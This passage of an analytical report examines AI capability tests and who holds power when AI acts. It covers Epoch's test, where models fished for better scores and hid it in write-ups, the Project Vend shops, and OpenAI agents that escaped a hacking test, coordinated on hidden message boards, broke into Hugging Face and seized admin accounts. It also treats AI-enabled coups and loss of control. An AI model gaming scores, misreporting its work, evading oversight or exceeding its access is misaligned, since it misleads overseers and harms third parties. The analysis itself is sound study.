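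The trial gives little reassurance about the worst cases. Experts might use the same advice much better, and the models are now more than a year old. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Inventing a training method

If AI could do AI research by itself, a shortage of skilled human helpers would matter less. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI describe a test of whether it can. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialized computer chips and asked them to invent a method for training a language model further. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

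Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 percent of that improvement, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and for improvements that broke the task's rules, Epoch put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported progress. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

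A model that can't invent a good method may still persuade someone that it has invented one. If a laboratory gave models more computing time for good reports, these models might have received it for theirs. The safeguard was that Epoch's researchers checked the work, which takes a lot of effort and becomes harder as the work gets more complicated.

Newer models that had probably read about the human method still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

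The Epoch result is consistent with METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, because AI can speed up a team a great deal without being able to replace it. A model that writes code and runs experiments saves researchers time even if they have to supply the best ideas. Applying known methods is easier than inventing one. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that failed Epoch's test, trained a smaller OpenAI model by itself from fairly vague instructions.

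The Decoder also reports Anthropic's estimate that people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in its research with Claude. If so, Anthropic delegated most of these decisions to its models before they could match human researchers at invention. How much a company delegates depends on whether the model's decisions are good and cheap enough, and they may be long before the model can do the whole job.

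### Shops run by AI

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, by contrast, describes a model that was given access from the start. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Willison, it could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the company's messaging system.

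Claudius, an AI shopkeeper, lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It had a budget and could buy and sell, but its judgment was poor, and its customers exploited its ability to trade better than it did.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to supervise Claudius. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 percent, giveaways fell by half and the business became profitable. The sums were still small. According to a summary by AllMind, the business had at one point reached $2,649 of a $15,000 quarterly target, and the project expanded to three locations.

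We can't attribute the profit to better reasoning alone because, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, the newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all arrived together. A shopkeeper who can now see what is in stock will probably do better without being any cleverer. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

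In April 2026, Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and put an AI called Luna in charge, with a starting budget of $100,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that there were AI-run stores and cafes by June.

The systems went from stocking a vending machine to managing a $100,000 budget in about a year because people decided to give them larger businesses to run, not because Claudius reinvested its profits or outwitted its owners. These experiments therefore fit better with the view that people can hand power to AI systems that don't seek it than with the view that a clever system will take it. They provide little evidence about whether Luna could keep the money if Andon Labs wanted it back, because nobody has reported such a dispute.

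### How quickly the results go out of date

Many of these failures may not last. In the spring of 2026, even the leading models had trouble with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. By October they won more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In February 2026, models failed every task when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65 percent of the grading criteria on a broader set of Epoch's tasks. Because the tasks differed, the two Epoch results don't give a precise rate of progress.

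Good test scores don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November, Epoch tried six models on real work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Kelly Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for such gaps. Many tests cover only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Real work also involves finding out what a task requires, which is usually given in a test question.

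Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Test results may therefore be least reliable when researchers need them most. Poor performance at running a shop or inventing a training method in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence that AI will remain bad at these tasks.

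Findings about control can go out of date for a different reason, which is that people can change what an AI system controls without changing the model. Luna's employer, for example, could double Luna's budget tomorrow. Nor does a more capable model necessarily control more, since it might prove another great theorem next month and still have no right to the prize.

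## Whose power it is when an AI system acts

It can be hard to say who is in charge when an AI system does something nobody asked for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some commentators wrote as if a new power had appeared, while others, partly answering a different question, saw a company that had failed to supervise its software.

### Four tests

We can find out who had power over an outcome by asking whose aims it serves, who could have stopped or reversed it and how hard that would have been, who would have changed it by choosing differently, and who is accountable for it. The answer to each question can be a different party.

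Suppose a ministry uses an AI model to approve its contracts. The model rejects a local builder's bid to repair a bridge, and a national construction firm gets the job. The model's developer trained it to prefer bidders with long track records, and the law bars officials from overruling it.

| Test | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whose aims does the outcome serve? | The construction firm | It wanted the contract and got it |
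| Who could have stopped or reversed it, and at what cost? | Parliament | It could change the law, which would take months |
| Whose different choice would have changed it? | The developer | If it had given less weight to long records, the builder would have won |
| Who answers for it? | The minister | The opposition can demand an explanation, and the builder can sue the ministry |

Someone can benefit from an outcome without having any power over it, as a farmer benefits from rain. The construction firm had power over the decision only if it could also have got other results if it had wanted them, for example by lobbying the developer.

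Asking who could have stopped something comes closest to the idea of power as control over outcomes. But a right to stop it gives little control if using that right would be ruinous, as it could have been for the pump company's board, or if nobody notices there is anything to stop.

Asking whose choice made a difference tends to produce too many names, since the builder might also have won by attaching one more reference. It can also produce too few. If 700 people drag a boat up a beach and 500 would have been enough, no one person made a difference, even though the group moved the boat. The test therefore has to cover groups as well as individuals.

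Who is held responsible for a decision depends more on laws and customs than on who controlled it. A minister, for example, may have to resign over a decision that nobody in the ministry could have changed.

### The case for looking at the company

Many people described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to all three words. In their view, a model's outputs come from human decisions and don't reflect independent intent, knowledge or agency. Agents can take many steps without anyone's approval, but people at OpenAI set these agents' goals and limits.

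In a longer report for Princeton University, Nguyen and her colleagues use the term "AI model hazards" for such failures, which they see as ordinary breakdowns of technical and operational safeguards for which the law can hold a company to account. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved as it did may end up building the company's defense, since the company can use unforeseeable behavior as an excuse. They would begin by asking who made which decisions.

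This is sensible advice for an investigator. After a boiler explodes, inspectors try to find out who skipped the maintenance, not what the boiler intended. The comparison is less useful for explaining what happened, because an AI system, unlike a boiler, can look for ways around its safeguards.

James O'Sullivan, an essayist who teaches at University College Cork, made a broader version of this criticism in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in December 2025. He argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control. In his view, it also lets AI developers present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and a few people making the decisions.

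He contrasts this imagined future with Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices set workers' routes and pace. The devices serve Amazon's aims and Amazon can change their settings, though a worker may feel that a machine is in charge. He also recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal power to do so, but it could not withstand the consequences of using it. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

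O'Sullivan shows who benefits from fear of superintelligence, but a claim can be true even if someone profits from it. Insurers benefit when people fear fires, and fires are a real danger. His proposals include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and limiting the most dangerous research by international agreement. Many people who fear an AI takeover want the same measures.

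### Control inversion

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues nearly the opposite in *Control Inversion* (2025). A tool gives power to its user, but he expects AI to do so less and less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, and eventually to absorb power from its makers. Winning the race to superintelligence would then determine only which company or country released it.

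Aguirre says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand what it is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons to think that they could not do this with a superintelligent system:

- If the system resisted, people would be in a contest with an opponent that was faster and better at strategy.
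- Even if it did not resist, it would think too fast and in too much depth for human supervision to mean much.
- Competition would push its owners to delegate more and supervise less.

He illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of the rest of the company. During one of her working days, the staff get through ten working weeks. If she takes a two-week vacation, nearly two years pass at the company. She can lose control even if the staff are loyal, because they can't wait for her answers and have to guess what she would want. They also have to decide which tiny part of their work to show her.

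One answer is that slow owners already control fast organizations. Shareholders who meet only once a year can still replace a board, because auditors and courts work at the same speed as the managers. Aguirre's chief executive could likewise hire fast checkers. But if the staff are superintelligent AI systems, the checkers would probably have to be AI systems too. The chief executive would then keep control only if people could build AI systems that they knew would report reliably on others. Aguirre accepts that developers might in theory keep control by using formally verified systems and expanding the systems' abilities gradually, but he thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

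His argument is mainly about who could stop a system. It leaves open whose aims the system would serve, which is why he distinguishes control from alignment. A superintelligent system might, for centuries, give people what they wanted even though they could not make it do anything else.

### Loyal systems and a few people

If developers solved Aguirre's problem and built AI systems that always obeyed, the question would be whom the systems obeyed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought. Anyone who has tried to seize a country has needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom might have refused. A general who orders a thousand soldiers to surround parliament has to worry about their loyalty, but would not have that worry with a thousand military robots trained to obey only the general.

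"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take power. A leader might openly make the AI systems in an army or government loyal to one person. A developer might build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would remain when other institutions adopted them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

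After such a coup, the outcome would serve the leader's aims, only the leader could reverse it, and the leader would answer to nobody. Nguyen and her colleagues would be right that a human was responsible, but there might be no court left to hold that person to account.

Aguirre's argument seems to conflict with this one, because he doubts that anyone could keep control of superintelligent AI for long. But both arguments could be right about different systems. An AI system might be capable enough to replace an army but too weak to escape its owner's control. If so, better control over AI would make an AI takeover less likely but could make a coup by the AI's owner easier, unless other people shared that control.

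### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other companies and researchers. The agents that broke into it were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out what the agents could do, and it meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. Some of their tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible, according to Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026).

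A technical report by OpenAI gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training got onto the internet, and an internal team saw one using an improvised message board around this time | It didn't shut the agents down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
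| July 5 | Another alert led staff to discover that agents had administrator control of an internal service | It took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | It didn't detect the break-in |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | It asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
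| July 19–20 | Agents gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own cloud systems, and OpenAI investigated an alert | It linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and stopped the test |
| July 21–29 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | It shut down the research models by July 23, except for one version that it found and shut down on July 29 |

Nguyen and colleagues emphasize that 64 days passed between the first warning and the last shutdown.

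Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between July 8 and 13. (Nguyen and colleagues list these figures under June 27, before the period the investigators counted.) About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and saw limited internal data.

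Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but relies largely on OpenAI's own account of what the company decided. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' complaint that attention has gone to the model rather than the management.

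The break-in at another company hardly served anyone's aims. OpenAI wanted an accurate measure of its models' abilities. The agents were mostly looking for information about the automatic scorer to get a passing score on impossible tasks. They had worked out the answers within hours but broke in because they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. Patel reports that it checked only the answers, so they did not need to break in to pass.

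OpenAI could have stopped the agents on June 27 with only a delay to a test. By July 20, it had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and start rebuilding a cluster of computers. It still succeeded, which supports Nguyen and colleagues' claim that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled. But people can stop agents only if they know they need to, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp in early July that the agents were communicating, although its own responders had identified the first message board on June 27.

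Experts disagree about how much difference better security would have made. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who says it is impossible to patch everything that a creative AI can do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety in nuclear plants, points out that the test environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often cut the physical connection to the internet. Doing the same here, as Khlaaf suggests, would probably have prevented this attack, but it would be much harder to do for an agent whose job requires the internet.

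Many other choices would have changed the outcome. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks or stopped the agents at either of the first two alerts. It later found that running its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some Hugging Face users had also left login credentials where anyone could find them.

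No single agent of the 700 was likely to make much difference to the attack, except perhaps the few that coordinated the others. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, and it would probably have failed if nearly all the agents had refused. OpenAI trained these agents, so their disposition to join was partly a result of OpenAI's choices, and both can help explain the attack.

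OpenAI has to answer for the attack because the agents can't. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have begun inquiries. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for it because it kept control of safety decisions. Yet Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. The relevant laws in California and New York apply only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

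### The argument over "civilizations"

Patel wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" arose at OpenAI, and compared two of the agents that coordinated the others to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called this account dangerously misleading. Marcus (2026) reprints and endorses Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth holds that the agents do not experience anything and were never alive, so they can't feel excitement or die. He thinks such language distracts people from OpenAI's lax testing, misleads them about why the agents acted and encourages calls for AI rights.

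Patel did describe OpenAI's mistakes, including the impossible tasks, so a careful reader would not conclude that the company had done nothing wrong. In the passage that Marcus reprints, Seth likens an agent running its code to water flowing downhill. This comparison explains too little, because it doesn't account for agents recruiting other agents. To explain the 70,000 messages, we need to say that the agents were trying to fool a scorer. We can say this in Harding and Sharadin's sense, that it is the best explanation of what the agents did, without implying that they felt anything.

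The word "civilization" is also misleading because it exaggerates the agents' power. Patel himself reports that OpenAI accidentally destroyed the first message board while fixing something else. The agents also had limited running time, and the leading coordinators of the attack had all stopped by the morning of July 12. The agents controlled parts of other people's systems for a few days but had no secure place of their own.

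Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, sets aside the human language and asks whether groups of agents can have abilities that nobody foresaw. Evidence from Wijk and colleagues suggests they can. The group of agents reached several milestones that the researchers think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, partly because some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. A company that tested each agent alone could therefore underestimate what 1,000 of them would do together.

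### Albania's AI minister

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, a virtual assistant developed by a government agency, minister for public procurement, though it apparently had very little to decide. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes Diella's task as independently assessing every bid for a government contract, to make tenders "100% free of corruption." But according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, Rama has said only that Diella will eventually help to evaluate tenders.

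Three months after the appointment, prosecutors put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest and took measures against six other people, according to Tirana Times (2025). They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in exchange for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and money. A month after the arrests, prosecutors had not formally charged the two officials, according to the news site Koha. In November 2026 the investigation was still open, and a former head of Albania's intelligence service faced two further charges, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026). These allegations concern the actions of people, not of the software.

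As long as Diella decides no tenders, it has no power over contracts. The appointment served Rama's aim of showing that the government was fighting corruption. Rama chose to make it and could presumably reverse it with little consequence beyond some embarrassment. The agency operates the software and so can change it or switch it off.

Diella's title of minister matters most for who is held responsible. Koha notes that the same prosecutors have arrested a former president, a mayor of Tirana and a deputy prime minister. They can't arrest Diella. Calling software a minister suggests that someone has accepted a minister's responsibility when nobody has. In this case the title protected no one, because the prosecutors investigated the people at the agency.

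The title would matter more if Diella began scoring bids. A corrupt official with access to the software could make it favor one company, and the losing bidders would hear that an impartial machine had decided. The official would have the power, and people would accept the decision because they trusted Diella. This would be a small version of the secret loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

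### Causing harm, paying for it and deserving blame

If a dog bites a visitor, the dog caused the injury and the owner may have to pay, but nobody thinks the dog is morally guilty. Causal power, legal responsibility and moral agency are therefore separate. Moral agency here means the capacity to understand reasons for and against an action and to act on them, which makes someone a fair target for blame.

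Causal power is a question of fact. Investigators need to know what the agents did, what they could do again and what would prevent it. A society assigns legal responsibility, and it can do so without first settling what an AI system is. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying American law on ultrahazardous activities to advanced AI. Under this law, a company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. If the same rule covered advanced AI, a court would not have to decide whether the agents had intentions, or whether OpenAI could have foreseen what they did.

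Nguyen and colleagues weaken their case by tying a company's responsibility to the claim that model outputs are simply the result of human decisions. If a company proved that its agents had done something none of its staff chose or could have predicted, that claim would look doubtful, and so would the company's responsibility, although Porcaro's rule would still make it pay. An investigator who took the claim literally might also see little reason to study how the agents worked together, and so might miss a danger that better management alone would not remove.

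People who blame rogue agents risk missing the easiest remedies. If they treat the agents' causal power as the whole explanation, they have no reason to ask why the on-call staff let the test continue, or why the responders' knowledge of the message board did not reach the people in charge.

If Aguirre is right, the decision to build a superintelligent system is the last one that people fully control, so the developer has more responsibility for that decision. A developer who says "nobody can control the system, so we can't be responsible for what it does" is overlooking its responsibility for having built it.

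Whether the agents deserve blame is much less clear. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they expected this to help the others. We would blame a person for that, but in a model it could mean that training produced accurate moral judgments without making the model act on them. Researchers could learn more by testing whether agents are less willing to join when the target is a hospital instead of a company that hosts data. Even if we knew whether the agents deserved blame, we would not know whether they can suffer, which matters more for AI rights. A mouse, for example, can suffer but can't be guilty of anything. Seth can therefore accept that the agents planned and coordinated without conceding anything about rights.

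Moral agency also affects who can hold power. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order may share the guilt and go to prison, which is a reason to refuse. No court can threaten a robot with prison. A leader who replaces soldiers with machines therefore removes both the people who could refuse and the legal threat that encourages them to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. This would restore some of the lost protection, whether or not a machine can deserve blame, as long as the leader could not retrain it.
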